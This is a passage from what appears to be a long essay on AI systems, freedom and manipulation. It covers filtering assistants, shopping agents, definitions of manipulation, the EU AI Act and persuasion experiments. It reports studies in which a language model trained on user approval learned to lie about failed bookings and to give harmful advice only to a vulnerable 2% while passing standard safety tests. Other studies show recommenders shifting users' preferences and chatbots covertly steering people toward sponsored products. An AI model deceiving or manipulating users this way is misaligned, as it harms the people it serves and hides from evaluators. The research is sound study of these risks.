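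Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, uses an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, which Danaher retells in an essay for the IEET. Torvald, a young banker, has great legal power over his wife Nora, but he dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything she likes. Pettit thinks Nora is still unfree, because she has to keep Torvald happy and needs his permission for anything unusual. She would be free if actual interference were all that counted. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the similar case of a woman who may vote only if her husband allows it, which he does.

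Danaher applies this to algorithms, arguing that freedom requires people to be able to count on not facing arbitrary interference in the main areas of life. Systems that collect data about people and use it to govern their behaviour make such interference possible, so they reduce freedom. By this reasoning, even a benevolent filter can dominate people by leaving them open to arbitrary interference.

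Unlike Nora, however, the pensioner can delete the assistant and ring a letting agent. Pettit is also concerned mainly with central choices, such as what religion to practise, whether to speak one's mind and whom to associate with. These might include where to live, but probably not what to watch on television.

Pettit counts power as domination only if it belongs to an agent, because otherwise even the weather would count as dominating people. Hoye and Monaghan, whose work Danaher discusses in the same essay, argue that mass surveillance involves so many people and systems that it works as if no agent were behind it, and that republicans should therefore recognise some agentless power as domination. Danaher is unconvinced, partly because Pettit allows that groups such as companies can be agents. The problem hardly arises in the example of the flats, because the company that could add fifteen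 points to a landlord's score is easy to identify.

The pensioner's main protection is that she can leave, and she could lose it. If every landlord in town rented through one company's assistant, she would need that company's goodwill to find a home, even if it behaved well. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, attributes domination by AI's developers and deployers to their greater decision-making power, opaque systems that make them hard to hold to account, and social structures that weaken people's ability to challenge them. Maas writes mostly about fields such as healthcare and public administration, where people often can't go elsewhere, and argues that making the software easier to explain would not be enough.

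So a benevolent filter dominates its users to the extent that they can't tell when it changes, can't challenge it and can't easily leave. It is less clear whether this alone makes their lives worse. A hedonist will see no loss if Nora is happy and stays happy. A desire theorist will say it depends on whether she minds needing permission. Rubel and colleagues treat any lack of freedom as bad, though other values can outweigh it. They also think that freedom requires more than the absence of domination. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community may have the means to leave and nobody to stop her, but may never have had the chance to form other wishes.

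### Many small dependencies

Filtered choices can matter in total even when each one matters little. The philosopher Tom O'Shea uses the term "micro-domination" for a problem that many disabled people face. Someone in a care home may depend on the staff's goodwill to get up, wash, eat and go outside. Each of the staff's decisions is too minor to take to a tribunal, but together they shape her life.

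Danaher thinks algorithmic tools can have a similar effect when people rely on them for routes, news, films and much else. Everything goes smoothly until someone stops conforming. He cites Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data, who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She had to keep it off social media and avoid paying by card for anything related to the pregnancy, and her precautions made her look like a possible criminal.

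Vertesi's story shows how hard it is to avoid being watched, but we learn less from it about whether anyone controlled her everyday choices. The comparison with a care home is further weakened because one institution decides when a resident eats and goes out, whereas the pensioner's map and films may come from competing companies. If they do, a map that sends her the long way round gives the film service no extra control over her.

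A single agent that handled everything would be closer to O'Shea's case. If it made twenty small decisions a day for her and biased each one so that it cost her 5p, she would lose £365 a year, though no single decision would be worth complaining about.

### Agents that buy and book

The legal scholar Michal Gal sorts algorithmic tools by where they get the user's preferences. Danaher reports four kinds:

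| Kind of tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | The user says exactly what she wants | She asks for a seat on the 9.14 to York |
| Menu of preferences | The user picks from options that the tool offers | She picks one of five flats |
| Predicted preference | The tool guesses from data about her and other people | A video feed |
| Self-restraint | The tool holds her to her long-term interests | An app closes her videos after ten minutes |

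Danaher thinks tools that follow stated preferences clearly support autonomy, while tools that predict preferences support it much less. He suggests that the law might encourage the first kind and discourage the second. Frankfurt's account supports this distinction, because what people ask for is more likely than what they click on to match the desires they want to have. But Gal's scheme classifies tools by where the preferences come from, which leaves open whose interests the ranking serves. The commission assistant asked the pensioner for her criteria, applied every one, and then added fifteen points for landlords who paid.

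The personal agents of late 2026, which buy and book for people, can act as all four kinds in a single errand. The pensioner asks for a train to York on Friday, and the agent books it. It also guesses that she wants an aisle seat, offers her three hotels and refuses to exceed the £80 limit she set last month. If she trusts the agent because she told it which train she wanted, she may not notice that it guessed about the seat.

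*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes assistants, which change which products people compare, from agents, which select a product and skip the comparison. Amazon's Buy for Me can buy from merchants outside Amazon's own marketplace, but it asks customers to confirm the order details first, so they can still refuse the purchase.

Being able to veto an AI agent's purchases protects a shopper mainly against mistakes. On the confirmation screen, she can see that the agent has ordered two kettles or is sending one to her old address, but she can't choose a better kettle that she doesn't know about. A seller may also be able to influence the agent without influencing her. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) mentions research in which shopping agents responded differently to sponsored labels and to platforms' endorsements.

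Constantly asking the user for approval would also defeat the purpose of having an agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) points out that an agent that always buys may exceed its authority, while one that always asks leaves the user supervising every purchase. Whether the agent should go ahead depends on more than what she likes. It also depends on how good the product information is, whether she can return the product, how the price compares with what she normally pays and whether to believe a claim such as "only two left". By these standards, an agent could reorder her usual tea without asking, but it should check with her before buying a holiday she can't cancel, even if it is sure she would love it.

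People value some choices partly because they make them themselves. Wall describes someone who always gets what she would have chosen but has no control over whether she gets it, and thinks her life still lacks something. Hardly anyone would mind this when buying a kettle, but choosing a birthday present for a sister is different. Danaher imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it, and admits that he could take credit only for buying and using the robot. Similarly, if the agent picks the perfect scarf for the pensioner's sister, the pensioner can take credit for little more than switching it on.

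### When to rely on a filter

In the paper on AI assistants, Danaher advises users to consider how many options there are and who made the tool. If the options are manageable and the user finds the company's motives or power abhorrent, she should probably avoid the tool. If there are far too many options and she has no objection to the company, she has little to fear. In cases between these, she has to use her judgement. In the 2019 chapter, he starts from the user's goal instead. When the goal matters to her and the choice is complicated, help may be worth some loss of independence. When the goal is minor and she could easily reach it alone, she gives up independence for very little benefit.

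This seems to conflict with Whitehead's case for handing over trivial matters, but the conflict mostly disappears if we consider difficulty separately from importance. Comparing eighty broadband tariffs is trivial but laborious, so the pensioner can leave it to an assistant. Choosing between four films at the local cinema is trivial and easy, so she gains nothing by asking. Choosing among the 300 flats is important and laborious, so she has good reason to filter them and then think hard about the results.

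Danaher also encourages people to trust their own judgement of how a tool affects them, since nobody is better placed to say whether a choice has made them happy. That works for films, because a user can watch twenty and notice that the suggestions are getting worse. It works less well for flats, because she may be happy in the one she chose without knowing whether she would have been happier in another. Before relying on a list of five flats, she could ask for all forty that met her conditions, or give the same request to another company's assistant. Reading forty listings at two minutes each would take an hour and twenty minutes, which isn't long for a decision about where to live.

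## When influence by an AI system is manipulation

The pensioner could partly protect herself against a biased assistant by reading the other thirty-five listings, but she still would not know whether the company had manipulated her. On Raz's account, manipulation would leave her somewhat less independent whichever flat she chose. Philosophers have been trying to define manipulation since the 1970s and still disagree. Software makes the problem harder because it often influences people in ways that nobody decided on.

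### Persuading, coercing, deceiving and nudging

Suppose a landlord wants a pensioner to sign a lease. He could persuade her rationally by showing her last winter's heating bills, which give her a reason she can assess. He could coerce her by threatening to evict her sister from another of his flats, which leaves her only one acceptable option. He could deceive her by inventing another tenant who will sign at noon. He could nudge her by offering a twelve-month lease as the default and letting her ask for six months instead. Or he could notice that she feels guilty about her sister and, every time she hesitates, mention how lonely her sister seems. Most people would call that manipulation, though he has made no threats and may have said nothing false.

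These boundaries are not always clear. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat deception as one form of manipulation, while Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, seeks a definition that separates the two. True statements can also be manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of persuading someone not to fly by telling them about recent plane crashes. Some nudges may be manipulative too. Susser and colleagues do not object to nutrition labels, which help people think, but they find it plausible that a canteen manipulates its customers by putting fruit at eye level, since this works best on people who don't notice. They add that placing the fruit there may still be justified.

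### Five definitions and a problem for each

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. She is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to work out why she was choosing as she did.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk answers with a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. His tactic is obvious, but it still looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases someone has tried and failed to hide a strategy, so strictly speaking they only attempted manipulation. That explanation doesn't fit this case, because Janice's father hid nothing and got what he wanted.

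Manipulators often need their victims to reason. A candidate with no religion might quote the Bible so that devout voters will infer that he shares their values. They reason well from what they know, and his plan depends on it. Cases like this count against the older idea that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message would if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would cover more cases, but too many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

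Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators trick people into faulty mental states: false beliefs, emotions that don't suit the situation, or attention to irrelevant things. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false suspicions and unwarranted jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but acknowledges that it avoids the counterexamples that damaged its rivals. The account has trouble explaining pressure, however. A teenager who asks his parents for a phone forty times has not given them a false belief or an inappropriate feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement, which is how he thinks pressure works. But parents who buy the phone to get a quiet house may be making a sensible decision, not a mistake.

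Klenk looks instead at the influencer, and argues that a manipulator picks a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. This account handles nagging well, but it may count too much as manipulation. A man who tells jokes to get a gloomy friend to a party chooses them because they work, and they give the friend no reason to go, but few people would say he manipulated his friend.

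Sunstein suggests that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". If the pensioner steps in front of a bus and a stranger shouts "Stop!", the shout works by startling her before she can reflect, so the definition seems to count it as manipulation. Sunstein could reply that the shout still respects her because she would want it, but then we need to know what respect involves before we can apply the definition. He offers the definition as an account of many cases, not all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for writing laws.

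Perhaps no definition will fit. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles the clearest examples of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that in practice, agreeing on the word matters less than identifying what seems wrong with a particular influence and asking whether it really is wrong.

### Four cases

The definitions come apart when we apply them to software. Assume for now that the companies intend the effects described.

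- **The silent list.** The pensioner asks an assistant for hotels in York. It lists five at around £75 and leaves out two equally good ones at £55, because they pay no commission. It does not tell her.
- **The labelled advert.** A search engine puts a hotel at the top of the page under a clear label saying that the hotel paid to be there. She reads the label.
- **The one-sided argument.** She asks a shop's chatbot about a five-year warranty for her washing machine. It gives three true reasons to buy one and never mentions that the warranty costs half as much as a new machine.
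- **The weak hours.** A video feed has learned that she finds it hardest to stop after ten at night, when she is tired, so it saves its most gripping clips for then.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Indifference | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent list | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled advert | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| One-sided argument | No | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
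| Weak hours | Yes | Yes | On the 2025 version | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts take "bypassing reason" strictly, and there seems to be good reason to reject that reading. It implies that the silent list is not manipulative, because she can compare the five hotels perfectly well, even though the company has deliberately kept information from her.

The labelled advert is manipulative only on Klenk's account, because the search engine puts the hotel first whether or not it suits her. It might not be manipulative if the search engine also checked that paying hotels matched what people had asked for. If Klenk's account is right, a good deal of ordinary advertising is manipulative, but I lean towards thinking the account is too broad.

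Whether the one-sided argument is hidden influence depends on what the customer knows. She knows the chatbot belongs to a shop, so she can allow for its bias, as a juror does with a barrister. If it had presented itself as an independent adviser, its purpose would be hidden. On the trickery account, the argument is manipulative in either case if it leaves her thinking the warranty is good value. Klenk would judge the argument by how the shop chose its reasons. A chatbot trained only to raise sales would give true reasons when they helped sell warranties and leave them out when they didn't.

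Only the weak-hours feed is manipulative on every account, at least with Noggle's revision, although it tells her nothing false. Suppose the app displayed a message at ten o'clock explaining exactly what it was doing. The influence would no longer be hidden, but if the clips kept her up until midnight anyway, it could still count as manipulation on the other four accounts. A rule requiring disclosure could therefore solve the problem with the hotels but do very little about the feed.

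None of this shows that manipulation makes her life worse. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that online manipulation reduces autonomy has to be tested. Manipulation can even help someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return, until a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Most of us would wish the friend had found another way, but would be glad that the woman stayed away.

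### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Software that keeps whatever lengthens sessions could end up catching the pensioner when she is tired, even if nobody at the video company decided that it should. If an employee had chosen that timing deliberately, we would call it manipulation.

If manipulation requires intention, software that has no intentions can affect a user but can't manipulate her. The alternative is to deny that manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many readers will probably dislike both positions, and describes some intermediate ones. Software might manipulate in a looser sense of the word, or its designers might be at fault for taking too little care over how it influences people.

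We already apply a loose standard to people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how, and that he may be unaware of this aim. A company that pursues longer sessions without checking what produces them seems to fit this description. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on whether an influence is accidental, so by its account a recommender system could manipulate people.

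Carroll and colleagues try to make the question one that engineers could investigate. They describe four features that a definition might draw on:

1. **Incentive.** Changing the user would raise the system's reward in training. To find out, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what. If a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through her tastes or moods, the system has an incentive to alter them.
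2. **Intent.** The system behaves as though it were planning how its actions affect an objective. This makes no claim about consciousness, and leaves the designers responsible.
3. **Covertness.** She is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
4. **Harm.** She would have been better off on balance without the influence.

Each of these features is hard to use as a test for manipulation. A system may have an incentive that it never acts on because it lacks the data or training. A system with random settings could do something manipulative by chance. People can't reliably report covert influence, since asking them whether an app changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. To judge harm, we have to decide what would have happened without the influence.

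Intent helps separate flukes from patterns. Suppose a letting app shows the pensioner gardens because gardens get her to book viewings. If she stopped responding and the app switched to kitchens, then to sea views, and kept switching until something worked, its behaviour would look like the result of planning. If it went on showing gardens, the effect was probably incidental. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar procedure, in which researchers change how a system's actions affect the world and watch whether the system adapts. Testing a commercial recommender this way requires access that companies rarely give.

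I find their treatment of covertness less convincing. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But Janice hated the guilt, so she wasn't persuaded, and her father left her free to go, so she wasn't coerced either.

### How training can reward manipulation

Language models can pick up manipulative behaviour from novels and websites in their training data. AI systems can also learn it through their reward. Suppose an app chooses between showing a pensioner gardening clips and clips about local burglaries over two evenings. The gardening clips would leave her tastes as they were. The burglary clips would make her anxious, and she would look for more of them the next evening.

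| Clips on the first evening | Minutes watched, first evening | Minutes watched, second evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Burglaries | 15 | 40 | 55 |

A viewer might watch for five minutes less tonight if she is shown videos of burglaries instead of gardening, but for twenty minutes more tomorrow. A recommender that maximises her total viewing time, rather than just tonight's, would therefore show her the burglaries. It can learn to do this from logs in which people who saw burglaries one day watched for longer the next, without being told to frighten her or having any concept of fear.

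The clips don't have to work on everyone. If they frighten a fraction *p* of viewers and the rest go back to twenty minutes of gardening, the expected total is

15 + 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 35 + 20*p*

which is more than 40 whenever *p* is above a quarter. If the app can tell in advance who will be frightened, it can show burglaries to those people alone, and it gains from doing so however few they are.

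Asking her to rate the clips may not reveal the problem. On the second evening she might give the burglary clips 8 out of 10 because she now feels she needs to know. She would have given them 2 by the standards she had the day before.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who tended to adopt tastes they expected their feed to satisfy. Some tastes made the users' choices more predictable. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the long run. The researchers then evaluated the users' choices against three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

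| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender did best on engagement, the only measure a company would normally see, and worst on the other two. It had pushed users into the same narrow range of tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less far, so making a system short-sighted doesn't entirely prevent the problem. The recommender in the last row was rewarded on all three measures, so it was bound to do better on the second and third, but it lost about 30% of the engagement.

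*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes an algorithm that recommended political content to simulated users. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones.

These simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and that real people's preferences are more complicated. If a real app frightened its viewers, they might delete it.

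### Chatbots trained on approval

A language model can exploit users without planning ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. They had it hold conversations of only one or two turns with simulated users, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process several times.

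Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and it learned to encourage drug use and violence in people who rewarded it for agreeing with them.

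The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users exploitable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. The burglary example would lead us to expect this of a system that can tell its users apart. Such targeting makes the behaviour hard to detect, since a tester who doesn't resemble the 2% will see nothing wrong. The model also scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

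The remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it mostly replaced lying with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

When the researchers let the model write out private reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that it may not reflect how the model reaches its answers. The written reasoning is therefore weak evidence for or against intent.

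No real people took part, and other language models produced the simulated ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters if even a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. They also point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is stronger evidence, because the ratings used in its training came from real users. It supports the claim that training on approval rewards flattery, but it is weak evidence on whether models single out vulnerable people, because the update went to users in general. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem if only one user in fifty had received the bad advice.

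### Preferences always come from somewhere

A defender of recommenders can reply that outside influences shape everyone's preferences. The pensioner likes roses because her mother grew them, and votes as she does partly because of a teacher. If outside influence made a preference illegitimate, she would have no legitimate ones. Some systems are also meant to influence people. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. This software has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without that incentive.

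One way to judge whether a system has changed people illegitimately is to compare them with how they were at the start, but this would count learning as damage. Another is to compare them with how they would have changed without the system. For a feed, the alternative might be random clips, a rival's app or no app at all, and the result differs for each. People's views might also have grown more extreme without the feed, in which case a feed that kept them moderate would count as interfering.

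Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like to be influenced and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. This works well for someone who asks an app to get her interested in mathematics. It works less well when people can't foresee the value of what they will come to like, or when the change itself produces the approval, as it may have done for the bus driver and his companion.

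It may help to ask whether the pensioner would keep her new preference after learning how she got it. Suppose the app promoted opera because the rights were cheap, and she came to love it. When she finds out, she will probably keep listening, because she still enjoys the music. Now suppose she learns that the app showed her burglaries because anxious people watch for longer, and that burglaries in her street have not increased. She then loses her grounds for the fear and has reason to resent what the app did.

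The company was equally indifferent to her reasons in both cases, so the two cases are alike on Klenk's account. The difference between them matters more to whether her life went worse. A hedonist would weigh the pleasure of the opera against the misery of the fear, and an objective list theorist could add that she gained an appreciation of music in one case and a distorted picture of her street in the other. The test can fail, because some people cling to a fear after its basis has gone, and a system that weakened her ability to reflect would also make the test less reliable.

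### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids some manipulative uses of AI outright. The ban in Article 5 has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
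3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the Act's text was final, propose interpreting the word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, and define intent as a systematic pattern of behaviour. Under that definition, a feed that learned to exploit the hours when users are weakest could count as purposefully manipulative even if no employee wanted it to do so. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other possible sources of intention: the designers, the product's purpose, the user, or effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence law. The Act's preamble makes this easier for regulators by stating that no one has to have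 intended the harm.

The harm condition excludes most of what this section has described. The silent list may well be deceptive and may lead the pensioner to book a hotel she would otherwise have passed over, but it costs her only about £20 a night. The preamble also says that ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with the law, which excludes the labelled advert. The feed is the most plausible candidate for meeting the harm condition, because small losses add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of losing years to mindless scrolling. A regulator would still have to show that the system impaired people's decisions, and many of those people would say they were just watching videos.

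The ban has applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best-known European cases about feeds, the Commission's actions against TikTok and Meta, rest instead on the Digital Services Act, which does not require the Commission to prove that anyone was manipulated. While regulators can use that law, they have little reason to attempt a harder case under the ban against a large platform.

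A separate ban in the same article covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Xu and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to define vulnerability by such lists, because it can come and go. A healthy sixty-year-old with a good pension doesn't easily fit any of the listed categories, but may become easier to influence after a bereavement. On their approach, a regulator would compare what a feed shows the same person late at night and in the morning.

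## How far AI systems steer choices and beliefs

To enforce the European ban, a regulator would have to show that a system changed people's decisions. Researchers have tried to measure such changes for rankings, shopping assistants, chatbots and writing tools. Most measured influence in general, so a large effect may come from good reasons as well as manipulation.

### Search results and feeds

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known early experiments on ranking in 2015. They gave undecided voters a mock search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top for some people and pages favouring the rival at the top for others. In five experiments with over 4,500 people in the United States and India, a biased order could raise the number who would vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 in every 100 voters to 60. Many participants did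 not notice the bias.

The Americans were choosing between candidates in an Australian election that most of them knew little about, and the effect was smaller among Indians who were about to vote in their own election. The researchers had also rigged the rankings, so the results suggest what a search company could do if it wanted to swing an election, but they are little evidence of how ordinary search results affect voters.

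Early experiments on real feeds found almost no effect on users' views. In the Facebook and Instagram study mentioned earlier, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether video recommendations lead people into narrower or more extreme views. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they altered the recommendations on a YouTube-like site to push participants in these directions, and found limited effects on their opinions. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania,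 while people who worry about "rabbit holes" usually have months of viewing in mind.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found a clearer effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023, when people could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so they could test the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

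| Change compared with people who did not switch (percentage points) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
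| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant, even though the half of the experiment that tested switching the ranking off had three times as many participants as the other half. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, they found that switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. It did not change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side.

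The researchers think the difference arises because people act on what the ranking shows them. The ranking showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users who were new to it began following those accounts. When other users switched the ranking off, they still followed the accounts they had picked up earlier, so they kept seeing many of the same voices. The 2020 study compared long-time users of ranked feeds with long-time users who had stopped for a few months. If the researchers are right, that study showed that removing a ranking does not quickly undo its effects, but it could not show that the ranking never had any.

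Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to a ranked one, although adjusting for age, education and similar traits made little difference. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020. In both studies, party loyalty and hostility towards opponents did not change. Opinions about a war or a court case seem easier to shift in a few weeks than these attitudes.

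A shift in someone's politics isn't in itself a harm. A newspaper can also change a reader's politics, and the user may think her new views are better. A more specific worry is that the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, so users had less to check their new views against. How the ranking worked also matters for autonomy, because users chose whom to follow from among people the ranking had shown them.

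### Assistants that favour sponsors

A shopping assistant may have only ten minutes to change someone's mind, compared with weeks for a feed. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading language models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

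| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

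The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without a warning said they had noticed any bias.

Putting sponsored books first did little to change people's choices, so the chatbot must have influenced them mostly through what it wrote. It wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and often added caveats to its descriptions of the others. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot was least enthusiastic about the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot adapted to each customer, but it suggests that playing down the alternatives could steer customers in a way they would find hard to spot. The pensioner is more likely to notice an assistant gushing about one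 hotel than giving a better one a single dull sentence.

Being steered toward sponsored books probably did the participants very little harm. The researchers had picked those books at random from the ones that matched a request, so they were on average as suitable as the rest. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as those who had used the search page. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points. A hedonist would find almost nothing to object to, but someone who values independence might still object to a chatbot deciding what four people in ten would read.

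Real sponsors may pay to promote worse or more expensive options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after being gently instructed to favour it. Users could largely prevent this by adding a short request, such as asking for the options in a table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two of OpenAI's. Such requests are easy to make, but customers would have to suspect they needed one, and nobody tested whether real customers would think of asking.

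### Which disclosures help

Telling people about the sponsorship helped much less than one would hope in the book experiment, though it should help if a hidden commission is what makes a list of hotels manipulative. The warning and labels cut the share of people choosing sponsored books by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison is also a little weaker than the others because the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one.

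Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a fuller disclosure by having 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label saying AI had generated the content. The third saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim.

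Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label did not reduce the effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Yet Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required a similar disclosure from chatbot providers since August 2026. They must tell people that they are dealing with AI, but need not say what the AI is trying to achieve.

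No group answered the questions twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the 12.6 points may reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups. The researchers also chose issues on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade.

This disclosure worked much better than "Sponsored". Salvi and colleagues suspect that their participants took the "Sponsored" label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot was arguing, whereas someone who has read the instructions knows to discount the arguments themselves. But shopping and politics differ in many ways, and no one has yet tested both kinds of disclosure on the same task.

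A disclosure can also make people too suspicious. The chatbot gave the third group the same kinds of facts and arguments as the others but swayed that group half as much. If the arguments were good, some people dismissed good reasons because of their source. The effect of disclosure may also wear off as people get used to such notices, much as they click through cookie notices.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

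*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbot. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people about 9 points out of 100 towards the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

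The researchers varied what the model knew about the person, how large it was, how its developers had trained it and what strategy it followed:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |

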